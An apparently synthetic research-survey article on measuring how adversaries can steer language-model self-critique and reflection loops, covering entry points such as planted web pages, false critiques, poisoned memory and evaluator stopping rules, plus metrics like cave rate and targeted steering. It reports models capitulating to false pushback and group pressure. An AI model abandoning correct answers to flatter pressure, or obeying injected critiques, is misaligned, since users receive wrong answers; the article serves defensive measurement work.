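# Measuring how easily self-critique and reflection loops in language models can be steered by adversaries

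## How a self-critique loop works and where an adversary can enter

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The simplest way to use one is to ask a question and take the first answer. Many systems instead treat the first answer or plan as a draft. A critic, which can be the same model, a second model, a tool or a person, writes a critique of the draft's faults, and the model then writes a new version. This procedure is a self-critique loop, which researchers also call self-correction, self-refinement or reflection. It may run once or several times.

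Developers add such loops hoping to improve answers, but revision can also make an answer worse, and an adversary may want to steer it toward a particular wrong answer. How far they can steer it depends on which texts in the loop they can write and how much each text influences the revision.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model drafts "Sydney". The same model then receives the question and draft with an instruction to look for errors. It writes that Sydney is the largest city but that the federal parliament sits in Canberra. In a third call, it reads the question, draft and critique, and answers "Canberra". Another round of critique finds nothing to fix, so the loop stops and the user sees the latest version. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into an initial response, feedback and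 refinement. For security, it helps to count the stopping decision as a stage too, because it determines which version the user gets. The text carried from one round to the next also matters because it can affect the answer the user sees.

### The main designs

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model all the jobs. Write *x* for the question, *y*₀ for the draft, *f*₀ for the first critique, and *p* for the instruction to revise. After round *t* the model M produces its next answer from everything so far:

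*y*ₜ₊₁ = M(*p*, *x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

Keeping the history lets the model avoid repeating a mistake, but it also keeps an early bad critique in view for every later round. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in Madaan and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4) or when the critique contains a signal to stop, so the same critique can both direct the revision and end the loop. Madaan and colleagues also reviewed 35 cases, from code optimisation and mathematics, in which the loop had failed to improve the draft. In 61% of them the critique proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it put the error in the wrong place. In the remaining 6%, the model misapplied a good critique.

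Critique and revision can also happen during training. For *Constitutional AI*, a project of the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. A model answered a prompt designed to elicit harmful content, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote the answer. This happened four times per prompt, and Bai and colleagues then trained a model on the revisions. The loop produces training data and does not run when someone talks to the finished model, so that person's messages never reach a critique step. Bai and colleagues found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals, and for large models skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. In the Self-Refine failures, by contrast, a bad critique usually accounted for the bad result. The task probably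 matters, because a model can remove offensive content without much guidance, but if it misdiagnoses why code is slow, it will fix the wrong thing.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents a loop for agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or searching. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third component turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson. The lesson goes into a memory that usually holds one to three lessons, and the actor reads the memory before trying again. Attempts continue until the evaluator accepts one. Developers still use this design. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that keeps at most three lessons and drops the oldest to make room.

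The loop depends heavily on its evaluator. In the programming experiments of Shinn and colleagues, the evaluator was a set of tests that GPT-4 had written for its own code. On MBPP, a set of Python exercises, 16.3% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, a similar set. Whenever a wrong program passed, the loop ended early with that program as its result.

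*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested a design in which the critic can also look things up, using text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and Llama 2. To check a factual answer, the model writes a search query, and software fetches the top page from Google and copies up to 400 characters of it directly into the critique. For the question about Australia, a stranger's sentence about Canberra would then appear next to the draft. To check programs, the model uses a Python interpreter, which returns results and error messages, and to check for offensive language, it uses a service that scores toxicity. On factual questions, the loop stops after three corrections, or sooner if the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row.

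Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, in which the model checks its work and restarts where needed before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an influential early example. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover it, describes how DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, with rewards only for right answers and correct format. The model learned to verify its steps and to pause and reconsider without being instructed to do either. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) links these behaviors to the longer traces the model wrote as training went on, while its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Reasoning traces are awkward for measurement because draft, critique and revision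 are parts of one continuous text, with no messages between them that an experimenter could intercept.

Many more designs have appeared since. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists self-critique, critique backed by tools, debate among several models, memory, and search over many candidate answers. A coding agent may combine several of these in one task.

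### What the critic knows that the model did not

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without outside feedback. The model rereads its draft but gets no new information about whether it was right. Outside feedback comes from people, other models or tools. Kamoi and colleagues count Self-Refine and the revisions in *Constitutional AI* as intrinsic, and CRITIC as a loop with external information. Reflexion fits more than one category. When it writes code, it gets results from an interpreter. In its question-answering experiments, the evaluator compared each attempt with the stored correct answer. Kamoi and colleagues call that setting unrealistic, since a user who already had the answer would not need the model.

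The stopping rule alone can give a loop feedback. If a loop stops as soon as an answer matches the answer key, it can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, however poor its critiques. Huang and colleagues attributed earlier reports of successful self-correction partly to this use of the answer key.

In an intrinsic loop, only the model adds text after the draft, so an attacker can work only through the question, any document under review, and the draft itself if the surrounding software exposes it. A loop that uses outside feedback gives the attacker more channels. Developers still have a good reason to use such feedback, because a model criticising its own work has the same blind spots it had when writing it, a problem that Tayal and colleagues call circularity. But a model is least able to check the information it lacked, so the most useful channel may also be the easiest to abuse.

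### Entry points

The researchers who introduced these loops wanted to improve output, and they measured whether it improved. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that people could steer a model towards harmful text and that their approach "does not explicitly guard against this". Gou and colleagues call in their ethics section for measures against malicious steering, but their experiments concern accuracy and toxicity. The prompts in *Constitutional AI* include attempts by hired workers to bait the model, but the hostile text is in the request, and nobody interferes with the critiques the model writes.

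Agents make it harder to determine which text an adversary can reach, because text from one source can carry over into another. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) describe an agent's memory at each step as a function of its previous memory, the new observation, its previous reasoning and the feedback from its last action. The next round of reasoning starts from that memory. A sentence on a web page can therefore enter as an observation and return later as part of the agent's memory. Arunkumar and colleagues warn about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model was only meant to read or assess, such as a web page, a document or tool output.

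| Entry point | Who could plausibly write there | Stage it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Draft or reasoning trace | The operator of the service; a developer whose interface accepts a partly written answer; anyone able to edit a saved conversation | The draft, and every later stage that reads it |
| User's reply | Any user; indirectly, the source of text that a user pastes in | The critique, with the user as critic, and the decision to revise |
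| Critic's message | The operator of a second model; someone who has compromised that model or the link to it | The revision |
| Text under review | The author of the paper, job application, code change or web page that the model is assessing | The critique |
| Tool results | The owner of a page that ranks high in a search; the author of software whose output the agent reads | The critique, and through it the revision |
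| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent summarised earlier; another user of a shared memory; someone with access to the storage | The next draft, and later rounds or sessions |
| Stopping decision | The author of the tests; the operator of the evaluator; anyone whose text sways the verdict | Whether another revision happens, and which version goes out |

Some of these kinds of access are much easier to get than others. Anyone with an account can reply to a model, but editing a reasoning trace normally requires control over the software around the model. An experiment that plants errors in a trace therefore mainly measures how heavily a model relies on its earlier text, and only secondarily what a stranger could achieve. Attackers also differ in what they know. A user can see the draft and tailor an objection to it, while the owner of a web page may not know what the draft says or which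 question the model is answering.

The rows also overlap. An attacker rarely sets the stopping decision directly and is more likely to influence it through a test that passes too easily or a critique that finds no fault. Similarly, memory retains text that came in through another row. Tayal and colleagues note that poor memories spread mistakes even without an attacker, and that injected memories may cause an agent's behaviour to drift from session to session.

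### Failure, noise and steering

A wrong final answer does not show that an adversary caused it. Suppose now that the draft about Australia correctly said "Canberra". The loop may still fail by itself if the critique wrongly objects, perhaps only because the instruction was to find errors, and the revision says "Sydney". Huang and colleagues observed such reversals with no adversary present. Noise may also degrade the loop. For example, a search may return a garbled page or one about another country, and the revision then goes wrong in no particular direction. In the steered case, an adversary wants the answer "Melbourne", which housed the federal parliament until 1927, and arranges for the critic to read a page supporting it.

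Accuracy alone does not show whether a page steered the model toward the attacker's answer or only distracted it. In an invented example, a model revises 100 correct drafts, and the attacker wants it to answer "Melbourne". In a neutral re-ask, where the model revises under the same conditions but without adversarial content, 10 answers become wrong, and 2 of those are "Melbourne". With an irrelevant page in the critique, 25 become wrong, and 4 are "Melbourne". With the attacker's planted page, 30 become wrong, and 24 are "Melbourne". The planted page produces only 5 more wrong answers than the irrelevant page, but six times as many "Melbourne" answers. The steering effect is the change in an outcome rate when adversarial content replaces the neutral re-ask, which for "Melbourne" is 22 percentage points.

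The noise condition is easy to leave out, but without it, we can't distinguish a model that any distraction can throw off from one that an attacker can control. These weaknesses need different fixes. Better filtering of irrelevant material might fix the first but do nothing about a page that is relevant, well written and false.

### Why attacking the initial prompt is not enough

Most familiar attacks on language models go into the first prompt. Their success rate against a system with a self-critique loop measures how often the attacker gets the desired result from the whole system, but it doesn't show what the reflection step contributed. The draft may already have been wrong, and the critic may have just failed to notice. Also, Self-Refine includes the question *x* in the drafting, critique and revision calls, so hostile text in the prompt reaches all three.

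Research on ordinary self-correction has already encountered a version of this problem. Madaan and colleagues reported that their loop raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67% on a task of writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback instruction described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they moved that information into the first prompt, first answers scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%, so the apparent gain from reflection had come from the incomplete first prompt.

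Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, show how to study the stages separately, though without an adversary. They asked GPT-3.5 slightly edited versions of each question and used the answers as drafts for the original, ten per question. This let them vary draft quality while keeping the question fixed. As a baseline, they passed candidate answers to the revision step without critiques. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, reflection helped only when the share of correct drafts was below about 50% for hard questions, 30% for medium ones and 20% for easy ones.

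The effect of reflection depends on the draft it starts from, and an attack on the initial prompt changes that draft. To measure the reflection step, an experimenter has to save a draft that the model produced from a clean prompt and continue from it twice, once with a neutral re-ask and once with adversarial content in a single channel. The model, settings and number of rounds must stay the same. Saving the critique as well, and giving the identical text to the revision step in repeated trials, helps separate failures in the critique step from failures in the revision step.

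## Scoring what a revision does to right and wrong answers

An experimenter can compare both the neutral and the adversarial revision of a saved draft with that draft. If the question has a known answer, the experimenter can record whether a right draft stays right or becomes wrong, and whether a wrong draft becomes right or stays wrong. The cave rate, *k*, is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after revision. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision.

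Each rate has its own denominator, but published figures do not always use it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for instance, gives all four outcomes as percentages of the whole test set. On two hard sets, right answers became wrong on up to 13.25% of all questions. Because the cave rate counts only questions the model first got right, that figure would mean a cave rate of about 17% for a model that started with 80% of its answers right, but about 44% for one that started with 30% right.

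### Break-even accuracy

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. After revision, the right answers are the ones the model kept, *a*(1 − *k*), plus the ones it repaired, (1 − *a*)*c*. Subtracting the original *a* gives the change in accuracy:

Δ = *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The change is zero when *c* = *a*(*c* + *k*), so the break-even accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *k*). Revision raises accuracy if the first answers were below this level and lowers it if they were above. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, November 2026), a study of how models respond when a user doubts them, states the rule in this form. The same equation had already appeared under different names that year. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derived it along with the break-even point, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) used it.

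Under this rule, more accurate models need a higher correction rate relative to their cave rate to break even. The correction rate must be *a*/(1 − *a*) times the cave rate, which is 4 times at 80% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. Reitich points out that at 95%, no correction rate can make up for a cave rate above 1/19, or about 5%.

The equation is exact for the questions used to measure the rates, but the rates may not carry over to other questions or procedures. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to another on 500 arithmetic problems. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones. A cave rate is therefore specific to the model, the task and the material the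 model is shown.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. An experimenter then has the model revisit these draft answers in two separate runs, one with a neutral request to answer again and one with a false critique that argues for a particular wrong answer.

| | Neutral re-ask | False critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | 720 | 560 |
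| Right, becomes wrong | 80 | 240 |
| Wrong, becomes right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 140 | 150 |
| Cave rate *k* | 10% | 30% |
| Correction rate *c* | 30% | 25% |
| Accuracy after revision | 78% | 61% |
| Break-even accuracy | 75% | about 45% |
| Right answers that end on the adversary's answer | 20 of 800 | 180 of 800 |

The neutral re-ask alone lowers accuracy by 2 points, because the model's starting accuracy of 80% is above the break-even accuracy of 75%. With the false critique, accuracy changes by (0.2 × 0.25) − (0.8 × 0.30), a loss of 19 points. Steering raises the cave rate by 20 points, from 10% to 30%, but lowers accuracy by only 17 points, because the neutral re-ask accounts for the other 2.

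Both conditions start from the same drafts, so the experimenter can also compare them question by question. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compares different kinds of user pushback this way, using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions on which two conditions gave different results. Under pushback, a Qwen model abandoned 41.8% of its right answers and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones, while a Llama model abandoned 43.1% and corrected 14.0%. At those rates, the break-even accuracy is about a quarter, and pushback lowers the accuracy of any model that starts above it.

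### Confidence and critique

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier split self-correction into the ability to keep right answers and the ability to fix wrong ones. Its Confidence Level is the probability that an answer is right after revision if it was right before, which is 1 − *k*. Its Critique Score is the probability that an answer is right after revision if it was wrong before, which is *c*. The paper writes accuracy after revision as *a* times the Confidence Level plus (1 − *a*) times the Critique Score, and subtracting *a* gives Lee's equation. It estimates the probabilities by sampling answers to each question repeatedly, which takes more computation than scoring one draft and one revision but makes the result depend less on chance.

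The models they tested are now old, but their results show why both numbers matter. The revision instruction only repeated the question. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers and Llama3-70B only 16.2%, but GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3% while Llama's rose from 78.2% to 79.5%. GPT-4 Turbo also changed 11.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its break-even accuracy was about 81%, below its starting accuracy. Llama changed only 2.8% of its right answers, and its break-even accuracy of about 85% was above where it started.

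Yang and colleagues also varied the instruction. A prompt that encouraged Llama3-8B to find errors raised its average correction rate over three tests from 29.3% to 48.7%, but also raised its cave rate from 9.1% to 32.2%. A prompt stressing confidence lowered both rates. So wording alone can make a model more willing to change its answers, whether they are right or wrong. In the invented example, by contrast, the false critique triples the cave rate and slightly lowers the correction rate. This suggests the critique misled the model rather than just making it more willing to change its answers, but confirming that would require checking which answers the model switched to.

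If the rates stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy towards the break-even level. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and found that the predicted curves closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds of revision. In the invented example, neutral re-asks would take accuracy from 80% to 78%, then 76.8%, and eventually to 75%. A false critique in every round would take it to 61%, then 52%, and eventually to 45%. However, the proof assumes that the model sees only its latest answer each time, whereas a loop such as Self-Refine also shows it the earlier critiques.

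### Targeted steering

Targeted steering is the share of initially right answers that become the adversary's chosen answer after revision. In the example, this is 180 of 800 (22.5%) with the false critique and 20 of 800 (2.5%) with the neutral re-ask. The steering effect on this measure is the difference, 20 percentage points.

This is better evidence of steering than a count of all changes, because distraction, like the irrelevant page in the "Melbourne" example, breaks answers without favouring the adversary's choice. With four options, random errors would fall on each wrong option about a third of the time. In the example, the adversary's choice accounts for a quarter of the answers broken by the neutral re-ask and three quarters of those broken by the false critique. The control is still necessary, because the adversary may have chosen the mistake the model was most likely to make anyway.

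Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found this concentration in real data. They told 23 open-weight models that several other models unanimously favoured a wrong answer. On the multiple-choice tests, they chose that answer with a formula based on the question's ID, so it could not depend on which wrong answer a model was already likely to give. The models switched from a right answer to the group's answer on 22.8% of questions in MMLU, 54.8% in GPQA (hard science questions) and 71.0% in SimpleQA (factual questions without answer options). When models abandoned a right answer, they adopted the group's answer between 84% and 89% of the time. The SimpleQA result is especially convincing, because a model that was merely confused would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong name or date as the group.

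Some of the right answers that models abandoned were probably lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses make up roughly 12% of right answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. When they kept only the answers that had survived a single dissenting model, the abandonment rates fell to 14.7% and 34.4%. This filter may be too strict, since it also removes answers that weren't guesses but that a model gave up easily. The true rate for answers that weren't guesses may therefore lie between the unfiltered and filtered rates.

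The cave rate and targeted steering both exclude drafts that were wrong from the start. An adversary who wants the answer "Melbourne" also benefits when a model switches from "Sydney" to "Melbourne", but under the four outcomes this change counts as wrong staying wrong. An experimenter who cares about such cases has to count them separately.

### Problems with single scores

Final accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. Zhang tested two models on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after revision, and none had changed from right to wrong or back. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell only from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but it had repaired 27 answers and broken 31. An adversary could therefore break 30 answers it cared about and go unnoticed if ordinary revision repaired 30 others. A large gain in accuracy can also hide broken answers. Llama-3.1-8B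 gained 25.5 points on the same problems while breaking 19.1% of its right answers.

Readers can't work out from published totals how many right answers a revision broke or how many wrong ones it corrected. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that self-correction took GPT-4 from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Reitich shows that self-correction could have broken anywhere from 8 to 17 right answers and corrected anywhere from none to all of the 9 wrong ones.

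Judged by the cave rate alone, a model that never changes an answer is perfect, even though it corrects none of its mistakes. OLMo-2 7B behaved this way in Lee's tests when it had to answer without reasoning. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on examples of keeping right answers, it kept 99.9% of its right answers on MMLU but corrected only 0.1% of its wrong ones. Training on a mixture of keeping and correcting examples can avoid this trade-off. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it gave better results on both measures than ordinary fine-tuning.

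A test with only false critiques would miss much of this damage, since a model is often right to ignore them. To detect stubbornness, an experimenter also has to give the model good criticism of wrong drafts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often a model gives up a right answer when the user offers no new information and how often it fixes a wrong one when it receives relevant evidence. Hussain and Nielbo tested defences both when the group was wrong and when it was right. The strongest published defence, a prompt called Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 points more of their right MMLU answers when the group was wrong, but they accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections when it was right. Scores like these can't go into the break-even formula together, because they come from revisions under different conditions, but they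 can share a control. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared both directions with a baseline in which the other models disagreed among themselves. Unanimously wrong groups increased harmful revisions much more than unanimously right groups increased helpful ones.

Without a control, an attack success rate includes answers the model would have changed anyway. The rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. If any wrong final answer counts, the false critique in the example succeeds on 39% of all questions, but 15 of those percentage points are drafts that were wrong and stayed wrong. If only right drafts that became wrong count, the rate is 30% of the 800 right drafts, and the neutral re-ask would have turned a third as many wrong.

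Current models can waver substantially even when the user doesn't object. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven models and, as a control, deleted only the user's objection. In Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, up to 26% of answers changed in the control. Similarly, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that, for most closed models tested, shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question changed answers about as often as asking the same question again. Without the repeats, those changes would have been attributed to the shuffling.

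Scoring software can also create false flips. If a reply reaches its length limit before giving a final answer, the software usually marks it wrong. A right draft followed by an unfinished revision then looks like a cave, and an unfinished draft followed by a complete revision looks like a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from real changes of answer. On two very large models, revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but there was no net gain on questions where the software could read both answers. An adversarial critique that makes replies longer could likewise inflate the cave rate. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong but flags them, while Huang and Zhang leave them out of the denominator. Either choice can distort a steering effect if one condition produces more unreadable answers, so experimenters need to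 report how many occur in each condition.

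## Self-critique with no adversary present

A steering effect is the difference between revisions made with and without an adversary, so measuring it requires knowing what revision does without one. Researchers have disagreed about that baseline since 2023, largely because they used different tasks and gave the model different information.

### Early gains and where they came from

In 2023 Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine improved scores by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. GPT-4's score on dialogue responses, which measures how often judges preferred each version, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On school mathematics, however, the three models gained only 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's critiques found nothing wrong in 94% of the mathematics cases, although about a quarter of its answers were incorrect. When an outside source identified the incorrect answers, the models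 could correct some of them, and the gain exceeded 5 points.

Shinn and colleagues also reported large gains from Reflexion the same year. GPT-4's score on the HumanEval programming exercises rose from 80% to 91%, and an agent in a text-based household game completed 130 of 134 tasks. The gain on HotpotQA was 20 points, but there the loop compared each attempt with the stored answer.

Huang and colleagues ran self-correction loops with and without the answer key. When they used the key to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Without the key, one round of self-correction lowered it to 38.1%. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key, but fell to 91.5% after one round without it and 89.0% after two. A key can produce gains even from guessing, since a model that picks another option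 whenever it is wrong will eventually reach the right one.

Part of the loss came from the wording of the critique prompt. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was told to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was told to verify the answer and explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that a critique prompt is extra input that can lead a model away from its best answer. On CommonsenseQA the wrong options often look relevant, so a model looking for faults has a plausible alternative to switch to.

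They also compared two ways of using nine GPT-3.5 responses on GSM8K. Having several copies of the model debate their answers reached 83.0%, up from 76.7% for a single answer, while taking the majority answer from nine independent attempts reached 88.2%. A loop can therefore improve on the first answer and still make poorer use of the extra computation than a majority vote.

In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues applied two requirements to the earlier successes: the loop must not see the right answer, and the first answer must come from the best prompt available. Reflexion's question-answering experiments and RCI, a method for computer tasks, failed the first requirement. Self-Refine and *Constitutional AI* failed the second. For instance, Self-Refine's drafting prompts sometimes included examples with the wrong target, and *Constitutional AI* never asked the model for a harmless first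 answer. Kamoi and colleagues found no major study published up to May 2024 in which a model improved its answers on general tasks through prompted self-critique alone.

Kamoi and colleagues did find exceptions. A model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than compiling the list. Self-critique also worked when the loop included reliable tools or the model had been trained on a large set of critiques. They concluded that models can usually revise well given reliable feedback, but have trouble producing that feedback themselves.

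Even under strict conditions, the results depended on the task. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers, criticise each one, and combine them. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 80.3% to 76.2%, but a score for similarity to the reference answers rose from 66.8 to 72.8 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

### Training a model to revise

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) presents SCoRe, a method that changes the model itself, unlike prompting. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely.

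The first method was ordinary fine-tuning on examples in which a right answer followed a wrong one. After this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash gained only 1.8 points from revising its answers on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Adding examples in which a right answer was left unchanged made the model stop changing its answers altogether. The fine-tuned model also got better at correcting a fixed set of old drafts but worse at correcting its own new ones, because training had changed the mistakes it made.

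Plain reinforcement learning on two attempts has another problem. A model can earn full reward by giving the best first answer it can and repeating it, so it never needs to learn to revise. SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards good second attempts while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

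*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. Repairing a wrong answer earns 1 + α, keeping a right one earns 1, staying wrong earns 0, and breaking a right answer costs α.

Before training, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, revision raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. The correction rate (the share of wrong answers fixed) rose only from about 10% to 14.5%, but the cave rate (the share of right answers broken) fell from 30% to about 2%. Together these changes moved the break-even accuracy, above which revision does more harm than good, from roughly 24% to 86%. The net effect of revision improved by 15.6 points, of which 14.4 came from breaking fewer right answers.

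The effect carried over to new programming exercises. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, where revision raised its score from 52.4% to 64.6%. Without this training, revision raised the model's score from 53.7% to 56.7%. They trained for only one round of revision, and in their sample instruction they warned only that there might be an error. These results don't show whether the cave rate would stay low if a critic argued for a particular wrong answer.

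### Gains on checkable answers

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested newer models without special training in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026). They ran five models on six benchmarks, with no tools or answer keys. Google withdrew a preview of Gemini 3 Pro partway through, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead on three of the benchmarks.

One benchmark was Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The model gets a formula made of clauses over true-or-false variables and must choose values that make every clause true. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them only requires substituting them into each clause. Stav and colleagues split BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, into multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They also took multiple-choice questions without images from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge.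 The other three benchmarks were word games.

In the table, accuracy and the two kinds of change are percentages of all questions, and the rates *c* and *k* follow from them.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, first → revised | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | *c* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 50% | 6% |
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 74% | 0% |
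| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 68% | <1% |
| SAT | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 58% | <1% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 0% |
| BBEH, short answer | Mistral Large | 17.0 → 25.7 | 12.7 | 4.1 | 15% | 24% |
| BBEH, short answer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH, short answer | DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 14.1 | 2.4 | 22% | 7% |
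| BBEH, short answer | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2 → 43.4 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 24% | 25% |
| BBEH, short answer | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9 → 82.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 9% | <1% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Mistral Large | 27.8 → 26.5 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 12% | 35% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 11% | 8% |
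| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0 → 47.8 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 27% | 23% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 → 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 25% | 3% |
| HLE | Mistral Large | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 10% | 63% |
| HLE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 12% | 77% |
| HLE | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 17% | 63% |
| HLE | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 | 19% | 52% |
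| HLE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 16% | 27% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved very differently across tasks when it revised its answers. On SAT it repaired 42 of the 57 formulas it had got wrong and broke none of the 177 it had got right. On multiple-choice BBEH it repaired 51 answers and broke 53, so its score barely changed even though 104 answers switched between right and wrong. On HLE it started with 22 right answers out of 200, lost 17 of them and gained 22 others. Accuracy rose only because there were so few right answers to lose. After revision, Haiku was right on 23% of the questions it had first got right and 12% of those it had first got wrong, which suggests its second answer was closer to a new guess than to a check of the first.

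In the SAT experiment, Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompt added no facts or constraints to the task. But it did tell the model to go through the clauses one by one, while the first prompt only asked for values that satisfied them all. Adding that instruction to the first prompt might have produced some of Haiku's 18-point gain without any revision.

Changes in the word games were smaller and less consistent. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words, Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and its average rose from 1.20 to 1.29, so frequent revision does not by itself lower scores.

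### How the baseline shapes the gain

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven correction methods in a benchmark, CorrectBench, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over models and over the methods that needed no extra training, scores rose by 12.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on MATH. Scores barely changed on CommonsenseQA and fell by 1.4 points on GSM8K. On GSM8K, simply asking for step-by-step reasoning in the first answer gave 92.0%, about as good as the best correction method.

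The GPQA gain may overstate how well self-correction fixes reasoning errors. Average accuracy before correction was only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four options, and one large model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored under 10%. Scores this low suggest that something besides wrong reasoning, perhaps unfinished or unreadable answers, was lowering the baseline. A second call could fix that problem without finding any mistake in the science.

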